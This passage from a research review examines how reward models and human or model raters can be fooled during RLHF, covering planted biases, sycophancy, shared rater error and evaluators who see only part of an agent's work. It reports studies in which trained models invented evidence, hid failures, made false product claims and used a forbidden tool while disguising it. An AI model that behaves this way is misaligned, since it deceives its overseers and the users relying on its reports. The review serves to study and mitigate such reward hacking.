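The proof uses an example with three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, and the proxy adds up all three. The correction removes length from the proxy. In the audit collection the three features are uncorrelated, but in the answers of the model about to be trained they may not be. Rewarding length then also promotes whatever tends to accompany length in that model's answers, and removing the reward takes this away again. If $\rho$ is the correlation between length and another feature, the correction changes that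 feature's average by $-\rho/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, there are four cases:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
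| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases have the same audit collection, proxy, correction and true reward, and differ only in the starting model, so they get the same scores on the audit collection. Knowing the true reward of the audited answers doesn't help, because what matters is which answers the policy will give after training.

"Substitution" is a slightly misleading name for the third case, because the definition counts any change in another unwanted feature, and here confidence falls. Confidence would rise if the starting model's shorter answers were the more confident ones. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that audits can miss harm, but it doesn't show that removing one bias usually strengthens another.

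The exception is an audit collection made up of the starting model's own answers, which an evaluator who knows $\beta$ can reweight to estimate what training will do. The estimate is poor if training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives. The general solution is to train one policy on the uncorrected reward and another on the corrected reward, then measure the true reward and the other unwanted features on both policies' answers.

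Lamparth and colleagues did this with a 3-billion-parameter language model and an existing reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) and repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
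| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, with no apparent problem in multiple-choice accuracy. But on open questions, the model became less accurate and slightly more confident. The researchers argue that reward models already tend to score expressions of doubt lower, and a length penalty discourages them further because they take up tokens.

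The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but the cause is less clear. Falling accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and expressing more confidence doesn't by itself make a model less accurate on trivia questions. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the trained policy's reward depended more on confidence than before, so the penalty may have reduced accuracy in some other way. The accuracy estimate under the largest penalty is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 29 to 52 per cent.

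They found the same weakness in an existing correction for length. Across five reward models, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to many prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The same-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-$n$ and GRPO, because both compare answers to the same prompt. The researchers also found that none of 30 published works on such corrections reported enough to show that the correction had succeeded.

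A testbed with one planted bias can't reproduce this problem, except through any flaws in its clean judge. The testbed would need at least two planted features that are correlated in the policy's answers. Wang and colleagues planted one bias per run and left combinations of biases to future work on detection.

### How do planted biases compare with real ones?

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured the flaws of five existing reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. Some of these flaws resemble planted biases. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average.

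Other biases vary more between models. The oldest of the five models favoured long answers, as the literature would suggest. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Planting a fixed bonus for length would simulate the oldest model's bias.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, differs most from a planted bonus. Fein and colleagues kept only questions where a reward model gave the right answer the higher score when the user offered no opinion. They then had the user suggest an answer, right or wrong, and recorded how often the reward model gave the higher score to the response that agreed.

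| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63% | 60% |

Ideally the first column would be 0 and the second 100, because agreement should be favored only when the user is right. No fixed bonus or penalty for agreeing can therefore be right in both columns. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length, doubt and position in a list by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity. The same method failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

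A policy can add "feel free" to a perfect answer and collect both the true reward and the planted bonus, but it can't agree with a user who is wrong and still be correct. The features that Wang and colleagues planted rarely force a choice between the bonus and a correct answer, so their testbed probably understates how directly a real bias can conflict with correctness. An experimenter could plant a conditional bias, such as a bonus for agreeing with the user only when the user is wrong, but none of the eight settings did.

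Fein and colleagues didn't train any policies, so their figures show what reward models would reward, not what a policy would learn. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to act as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward kept rising, but the policy's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

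Another language model read answers during a parallel run and identified 20 undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. Over 90 per cent of the first policy's final replies had at least one of these habits, and the average reply had more than four. In a second task, which was story writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Nobody would have thought to plant a preference for the word "galactic". Some of these habits are also harmless in a single answer. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent, but a judge that evaluates one reply at a time has no grounds to penalise any of them. The second judge in Wang and colleagues' testbed also evaluates one answer at a time, so a planted bonus of this kind can't depend on how repetitive the policy has become. After Baldo and colleagues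 retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, training against the new version still led to reward hacking.

### What the experimenter decides in advance

Planting a bias supplies a systematic error of known size, which neither random label flips nor a gold reward model can do, and it makes the resulting loss measurable. But the experimenter's choices largely determine the testbed's results. The smallest bonus that Wang and colleagues tried was 0.3, nearly a third of the whole range of clean scores, so their results don't show how small a bias can be and still cause hacking. The features they chose are simple enough for a second judge to detect with a yes or no. Lyu and colleagues had to choose how often the policy would cheat at the start, and that choice helped determine which loophole it found first.

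Neither testbed contains adversarial Goodhart, because the policies have no goal other than the score. A policy with another goal could exploit a planted weakness.

The biased judge is also a fixed function, so it gives the same bonus for the ten-thousandth "feel free" as for the first. A person reading the same phrase every day might start to ignore it or to trust the model more because of it, and either response would change which answers earn a reward.

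## What do gold labels taken from humans fail to reveal?

Gold labels taken from humans can't reveal an error that the humans share. If a testbed uses people's ratings as the true reward, it can show how closely a reward model reproduces those ratings, but not whether the ratings are right.

### Why shared error cancels out

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a form of measurement, in which each label is the truth plus several kinds of error. Applied to ratings, their model gives the score $H_{ij}$ that person $i$ assigns to answer $j$ as

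$$H_{ij} = R^*_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ij}.$$

Here $\beta_j$ is error that the answer itself causes in everyone who rates it, for example because the answer is hard to check. The term $\rho_i$ is error from a person's lasting tendencies, such as leniency, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is error from passing influences, such as tiredness.

Averaging over many people removes $\sigma_{ij}$. It reduces $\rho_i$ to the group's average leaning, $\bar\rho$, which is zero only if the individual leanings balance out. It doesn't reduce $\beta_j$ at all. A reward model fitted to these ratings learns the average rating $\bar H_j$, plus some mistake of its own, $\delta_j$. So

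$$R^{\text{train}}_j - R^*_j = \delta_j + \beta_j + \bar\rho, \qquad\text{but}\qquad R^{\text{train}}_j - \bar H_j = \delta_j.$$

The left-hand equation gives the actual proxy error, and the right-hand equation gives the error an experimenter measures when the average rating serves as gold. The shared terms are in both the training reward and the gold label, so they cancel in the right-hand equation. This is why a perfectly fitted reward model still picked the fluent wrong answer in the earlier example with four answers.

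Collecting more labels doesn't expose the shared error either. It only makes the wrong verdict look more certain, as the earlier comparison with random label flips showed.

Chew and colleagues tested their model on 500 pairs of sentences, where four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Taking the consensus as the truth, they found that the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous pairs. But if all four annotators had made the same mistake, their labels would have counted as correct. Chew and colleagues also tried counting a label as wrong only if the annotator rejected it on review two months later. By that standard, errors were somewhat less common on ambiguous pairs, but it too misses any mistake the annotator doesn't notice on review.

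Raters can end up with the same error in several ways. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that annotators who must pick text that meets certain constraints may all come to prefer evasive answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods of distressing work could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, which checks on agreement would miss. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but haven't measured the effect.

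Some evidence suggests that rater inconsistency is partly systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that it leaned in particular directions in two preference datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This doesn't establish which verdict was right, but it shows that the human label for those prompts depended on which annotators the researchers counted.

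A mild preference shared by raters can change a model's behaviour a lot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons, so that only the raters' preferences can bias it. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer's reward is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If these are the only two answers and the KL penalty has weight $\lambda$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{1/\lambda}$. A model that agreed 20 per cent of the time before training will agree 27 per cent of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 65 per cent with $\lambda = 0.2$, and 94 per cent with $\lambda = 0.1$. Gold labels from the same raters would show each of these increases as an improvement.

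### Checking raters against an answer key

To detect shared error, an experimenter needs a true reward from another source. Wen and colleagues used two tasks that provide one. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. Its answer key comes from three to five readers who had no time limit, and the model chooses between two answers and argues for its choice. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

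The researchers trained language models with 7 billion parameters on three rewards. For the reading questions, they trained one reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models, and another on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. Raters in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest official tests. This reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than that between correctness and the raters' verdicts (0.49).

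They then hired 35 people to judge answers to the reading questions, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
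|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. If the raters' approval had been the gold label, all three would have counted as successes. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase in that column can't be explained by a change in which problems the model failed.

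Even before training, the raters were wrong over 40 per cent of the time on the reading questions, where guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent. Three minutes is very little time to check a claim against 5,000 tokens of text. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the decline in accuracy, since raters spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

Raters' comments and the outputs suggest how the trained models won approval. On reading questions, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The logic of their incorrect programs was harder to follow, so raters relied on their own tests. One such program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones.

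As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the answer key. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong answers rose far less. This suggests the cause was the flawed rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

In Goodhart terms, the failure is mainly causal, because a persuasive argument raises approval without making the answer more correct. It isn't adversarial in the narrow sense, since nothing in the experiment suggests that the models had any goal besides the reward.

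### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this experiment but ended up disputing it. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), reports two serious problems in the code for the reading task. One is that the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right even though it could not be checked against the story.

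The policy also received too little of the story, because the code cut passages to roughly a tenth of their average length. The critics had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 86 to 88 per cent lacked enough information to answer the questions. Training on such passages can hardly teach a model to answer correctly, though it can still teach the model to sound right. In the critics' reruns, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

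Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52 to about 50. The training reward and the true reward rose together, so there was no reward hacking.

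They also reintroduced the two flaws, the shortened passages and the missing story, while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the training reward rose. This run contradicts the critics' conclusion that the two flaws fully explain the original reward hacking, because the flaws were present but hacking, as they define it, did not occur. The choice of model or the reasoning step must also matter. Their definition is also stricter than the original claim requires. If accuracy stays flat while arguments become more persuasive, raters will approve more wrong answers even though the true reward hasn't fallen.

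Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the 28 per cent of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also did not retrain models with the task-specific reward or on the programming task. For the latter, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training on annotators' judgments.

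Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the whole story either, and that people with little time can't check a long text. They maintained that the deception was unintended but granted that intention is a matter of degree. The critics answered that the paper never mentioned these limits and that judges in the earlier experiments had other aids.

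The critique weakens the claim about training much more than the finding about raters. The raters had the passage and still approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, which is direct evidence of rater error under time pressure, however the answers were produced. But the reward model couldn't see the passage, which made persuasion almost the only way to earn reward, so the experiment can't show how often a model trained in a sensible setup would exploit the same weakness. The programming result holds up better, although its reward was the researchers' own imitation of a hurried rater and so resembles a planted bias.

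### Do raters reward agreement?

Sycophancy is the most studied candidate for an error that raters share. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a collection of crowd-workers' choices published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, but no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

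Sharma and colleagues then tested people on 266 common misconceptions for which the researchers knew the right answer. Five crowd-workers without internet access compared a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the false answer higher 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful answer did not explain the correction, the model scored the false answer higher 95 per cent of the time across the whole set.

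The false answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had told a model to write them and kept the best of 4,096 attempts. The result shows what can mislead raters rather than what they normally see. In other tests, selecting answers with the same reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Meta, separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. It graded 41,783 examples, drawn from three datasets, in which a user had made a claim. The table gives the share of comparisons where the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share where it was less agreeable.

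| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is for agreeing with users who are right. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly prefer answers that endorse invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators, who come from five countries, slightly prefer answers that don't. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour depending on which group supplied a testbed's gold labels.

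The study has a similar measurement problem. The researchers used a language model to label which claims were valid and which answers were agreeable, and its labels matched their own judgments on 92 per cent of 299 examples. That check would miss any mistake the model and the researchers shared.

Rater error in preference data may also explain less of the sycophancy in finished models than researchers have assumed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. The models were about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. The preference stage increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. All three models learned directly from preference pairs, without the separate reward model of standard RLHF, so the study doesn't test what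 happens when a policy optimises hard against a learned reward. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a reward that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it away, wherever it came from.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each question, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-$n$ sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The answer key shows that the reward is wrong, but not whether the error comes from the raters' preferences or from the reward model's failure to learn them.

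### Designs that can expose rater error

An answer key has errors too. If the raters' shared error on an answer is $b$ and the key's error is $b_{\text{key}}$, the measured gap is

$$R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{key}} = \delta + b - b_{\text{key}}.$$

Gold labels reveal raters' errors only where the labels and the raters disagree, so the labels' independence from the raters matters more than their authority. A program's tests are useful because fluent explanations don't affect them, although even 34 tests can miss a bug. QuALITY's gold labels can reveal mistakes that people make in a hurry, but not misreadings that careful readers also make.

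Even with unlimited time to check summaries written by a model, people in an experiment cited by Casper and colleagues missed over half of the critical errors. For tasks like this, the reference labels need to come from people who know more than the raters. In a "sandwiching" design, non-experts judge a model's answers and experts then check those judgments. Sharma and colleagues imitated this by denying crowd-workers internet access on questions whose answers were already known. With real experts, the design could extend to fields such as medicine or law, where many questions have no existing answer key.

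Comparing groups of raters can also expose an error without a key, if the groups don't share the error. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who write a prompt and then rate the answers will reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they are more likely to hold any mistaken belief the prompt expresses. An experimenter could test this by having both groups rate the same answers. A difference in ratings would show that at least one group's ratings depend on something besides answer quality.

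Testing whether training exploits rater error also requires training a policy. The experimenter collects ratings from non-experts, fits a reward model that sees everything the raters saw, trains a policy on it, and has experts score the results. A control policy trained on the experts' scores would show how much of the loss comes from the non-experts' ratings. New non-experts should then judge the wrong answers from before and after training, because the remaining mistakes can become harder to spot even if overall accuracy improves.

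## What error arises when the evaluator sees only part of what happened?

An evaluator who sees only part of what happened has to guess the rest, and training then favours behaviour that leads to favourable guesses. In the three-layer scheme, this is rater error caused by missing information rather than poor judgement. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early case, from 2017, in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp on screen, so the evaluators approved.

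Testbeds often limit what the agent can see, but rarely what the evaluator can see. The COVID simulator, for example, hid the true number of infections from the policy, but its reward was a formula, so no evaluator had to guess what had happened. The closest case so far to an evaluator with a limited view is the traffic proxy that measured speed only near the merge. That formula left out the other roads, whereas a person would form some belief about them.

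### Believed return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an agent that sees everything and a human who doesn't. Write $s$ for the full course of events in one run of a task, $G(s)$ for its true return (the total reward over the run), and $O(s)$ for what the human observes. The human has a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which is the probability that some course of events $s'$ lies behind the observation, and rates the run by its expected return under that belief:

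$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

The human compares runs according to the Bradley–Terry model, but uses believed returns instead of true ones. If the same events always produce the same observation, the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, from unlimited comparisons. Training therefore maximises the average believed return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the average true return, $J$.

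The human can be wrong about a run in either direction. Its overestimation error is $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and its underestimation error is $\max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Lang and colleagues average each error over a policy's runs and define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher believed return.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return. It pays too much to make its good work visible.

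They prove that if a policy is optimal under such feedback but not truly optimal, it shows at least one of these failures relative to a truly optimal policy. For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals $J_{\text{obs}} - J$, the return the evaluator believes the policy achieved minus its true return. The trained policy's $J_{\text{obs}}$ is at least as high as the truly optimal policy's and its $J$ is lower, so its difference is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation on average.

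### A worked example

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time and earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. When the evaluator can't see the outcome, they assign a probability of 0.6 to success. If the log shows every outcome, the measured return equals the true return, 0.5. If the agent hides only its failures, it gets 1 for each success and 0.6 for each failure, so the measured return rises to 0.8 even though the agent succeeds no more often.

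This is deceptive inflation, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because hiding didn't lower the true return, which is still 0.5. The theorem applies once the agent gives up true return to look better. Suppose the log records only errors, so successes don't appear by default. The agent can display a success, which raises its measured value from 0.6 to 0.9 but lowers its true value from 1 to 0.9.

| Policy | True return | Measured return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
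|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the log alone | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Display successes | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide failures | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Do both | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 |

Training picks the last policy, which shows both failures relative to leaving the log alone.

A more suspicious evaluator doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then has less reason to hide failures but more reason to spend effort proving its successes. If the evaluator's belief in an unseen success drops from 0.6 to 0.2, hiding failures adds 0.10 to the measured return instead of 0.30, but displaying successes adds 0.35 instead of 0.15.

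Lang and colleagues found a more damaging version in a small simulated experiment. An agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and may then try to install a toolkit, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. Suppressing the error message subtracts another 1. In one setting the toolkit installs only 10 per cent of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But the simulated human is 90 per cent sure that a log with no mention of the toolkit conceals a failed attempt, and so values stopping at −4.4. Trying openly returns −2.5 on average. Because this is higher than −4.4, training produced an agent that attempts the installation even though it will probably fail.

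Sometimes no way of rating observations leads to the best policy. Suppose result A is bad, B is acceptable and C is better, but B and C look alike, and attempts at C occasionally end in A. If the evaluator rates the shared appearance above A, the agent aims for B rather than C, because aiming for B produces that appearance every time. If the evaluator rates it below A, the agent aims for A.

### When do the ratings reveal the true return?

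A developer who knows what the evaluator believes can try to work backwards from the ratings. In the example, a silent log gets 0.6. If $a$ is the value of a silent success and $b$ the value of a hidden failure, the developer learns only that

$$0.6a + 0.4b = 0.6.$$

The intended values, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, satisfy this equation, but so do $a = 0$ and $b = 1.5$, which would make a hidden failure the best outcome. Collecting more ratings of silent logs only confirms the 0.6. The developer needs another constraint, such as knowing that a failure is worth 0 whether or not anyone sees it.

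Lang and colleagues give the general condition. Two return functions produce the same ratings, up to a constant, if their difference $D$ averages to zero under every belief the human can have:

$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, D(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o.$$

A return must also be a sum of rewards for individual situations, which rules out many candidates for $D$. If only $D = 0$ is left, the ratings determine the true return up to a constant. Otherwise, the remaining ambiguity can be large enough to make a harmful policy look optimal.

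They tested this in four settings of two toy installation tasks, where they knew the simulated human's beliefs exactly. Ordinary training never found the truly optimal policy, while training that took the beliefs into account found it in three settings. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the theory predicted the ratings would remain ambiguous in that setting.

The method depends on knowing the evaluator's beliefs. If a failure is worth 0, a rating of 0.6 could mean that a success is worth 1 and the evaluator is 60 per cent sure of it, or that a success is worth 0.75 and the evaluator is 80 per cent sure. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for raters who compare answers with limited attention: a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind can't separate what the raters value from what they noticed. Lang and colleagues prove that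 small mistakes about the beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided the correct beliefs would leave no ambiguity.

But nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré model beliefs about a limited set of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. They also prove that the developer can replace the exact belief model with a more flexible one, provided it can represent everything the exact model can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building this flexible model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested the idea.

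The evaluator can also avoid this error by knowing the policy. An evaluator who knows that the agent hides only failures will read silence as failure, and the measured return in the first example drops back to 0.5. Lang and colleagues prove that believed and true return are equal whenever the human knows the policy and reasons perfectly about it, though they call this assumption unrealistic. The policy also changes during training, so the evaluator would have to know how it changes.

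### Experiments that limit the evaluator's view

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experimental counterpart to the theory. It trained chatbots as shopping assistants. The chatbot sees a table of each product's features and price, but the customer has to ask the chatbot for this information. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product they buy lacks a required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product costs $400 gives 0.8.

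A language model played the customer and rated the service. When it rated the service before learning how the purchase turned out, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer required. When the model gave its ratings after learning the outcome, satisfaction and utility rose together.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way.

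| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows almost no difference, so an experimenter who took immediate satisfaction as the true reward would have rated the two chatbots about equally. The comparison isolates the cause fairly well, because the main change between the two training runs was what the rater knew. But a language model gave the training ratings, so the study doesn't measure how strongly real customers' ratings would push a chatbot towards false claims.

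Liang and colleagues describe their problem as one of prediction, in which the chatbot influences what customers expect to happen. Lang and colleagues' model excludes this influence because observations in it depend on the state of the world, not on what the agent says about it. But a shopping assistant, or a booking assistant that reports a failed booking as a success, supplies much of the evidence people use to judge it.

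A later experiment hides the agent's methods from the evaluator instead. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on rewards based on the final outcome. In a question-answering task, the models could use a forbidden tool that gave access to the correct answers. Training raised the tool's use from under 1 per cent to almost 100 per cent, and success without it fell to zero, from 16 to 33 per cent before training. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, the model also presented the result as coming from an ordinary web search.

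The paper's results don't support its claim that training drove deception to nearly 100 per cent in all three tasks. In a role-playing task, the three models' deception rates after training were 93, 77 and 31 per cent, and two of the models deceived less than before. In a shopping task, forbidden tool uses per episode also fell, to about one. Only the question-answering task provides clear evidence that outcome-only rewards taught the violation.

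In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied only the information given to language-model judges. Without the source documents, three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 on a test of spotting unsupported claims, where 0.5 is chance. With the documents, they scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Access to the documents made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

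They also had a model revise its answers using the judge's feedback. On an instruction-following task, the share of constraints it met fell from 84 to 70 per cent when the judge hadn't seen the instructions, but reached 87 per cent when the model was only told to revise. No training took place, so this is evidence about misleading feedback, not about what a policy would learn from it. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the reward model had much the same limitation by accident, because it never saw the story.

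### A fuller view may not be enough

Showing the evaluator more helps only if it uses the added information. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a language-model judge read whole conversations, including every tool call, and still missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When it also had the server's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Fixed rules that directly checked the tool calls caught the violations.

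Li and colleagues had a second model monitor the agent by reading its whole record and reporting cheating. They penalised the agent when a verifier upheld the report. In the question-answering task, agents still used the forbidden tool 25 to 97 per cent of the time when the monitor stayed fixed, but forbidden use fell to zero when the monitor trained alongside the agent.

Rewarding honesty is another option. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models a developer who penalises detected cheating, rewards a coding agent for reporting that a task can't be solved, and checks a sample of those reports. Concealed cheating spreads at first, but the agent gradually switches to honest reports because they earn more reward. In the worked example, the reward for honestly reporting a failure would have to exceed 0.6, the value of hiding it.

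*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that raters may instead score an honest report of partial work below a claim to have finished, in which case training would penalise disclosure. It also points out that if the work takes little effort during training, a model may always do what it reports, and the difference between doing the work and claiming to have done it would appear only later, when the work takes more effort. A testbed could miss the error for the same reason, so it needs tasks on which making a false claim takes less effort than doing the work.

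### Does the agent have to intend it?

Deceptive inflation, as Lang and colleagues define it, doesn't require intent. A policy may hide failures only because runs that happened to lack the error message got higher ratings. This is causal Goodhart, because hiding failures raises the measure without improving performance on the task. It can also involve a change of regime. The belief of 0.6 may have been accurate for earlier agents, whose logs were silent whatever the outcome, but once a policy hides only failures, every silent log comes from a failed run.

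Concealment isn't proof of bad aims. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may sometimes do best by withholding information, for example when the person makes more mistakes if they see all the details.

The error becomes adversarial when an agent with its own aim exploits what the evaluator can't see. Two actions that leave the same log get the same rating, so maximizing the rating doesn't favor either one. The agent can therefore choose the action that serves its aim without losing reward, and further training on the same ratings won't discourage that choice.

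None of these experiments trained an agent to have such an aim. The closest is Li and colleagues' role-playing task, where some prompts told the model to play a professional with a hidden motive, such as earning secret commissions by recommending expensive brands. The motive was part of the assigned role, and the training reward was still a reward model's score. A direct test would give agents with and without the aim a choice between actions that look identical to the evaluator. If only the agents with the aim consistently chose the action that served it, the difference couldn't come from the ratings.

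## What do small testbeds for reward tampering add?

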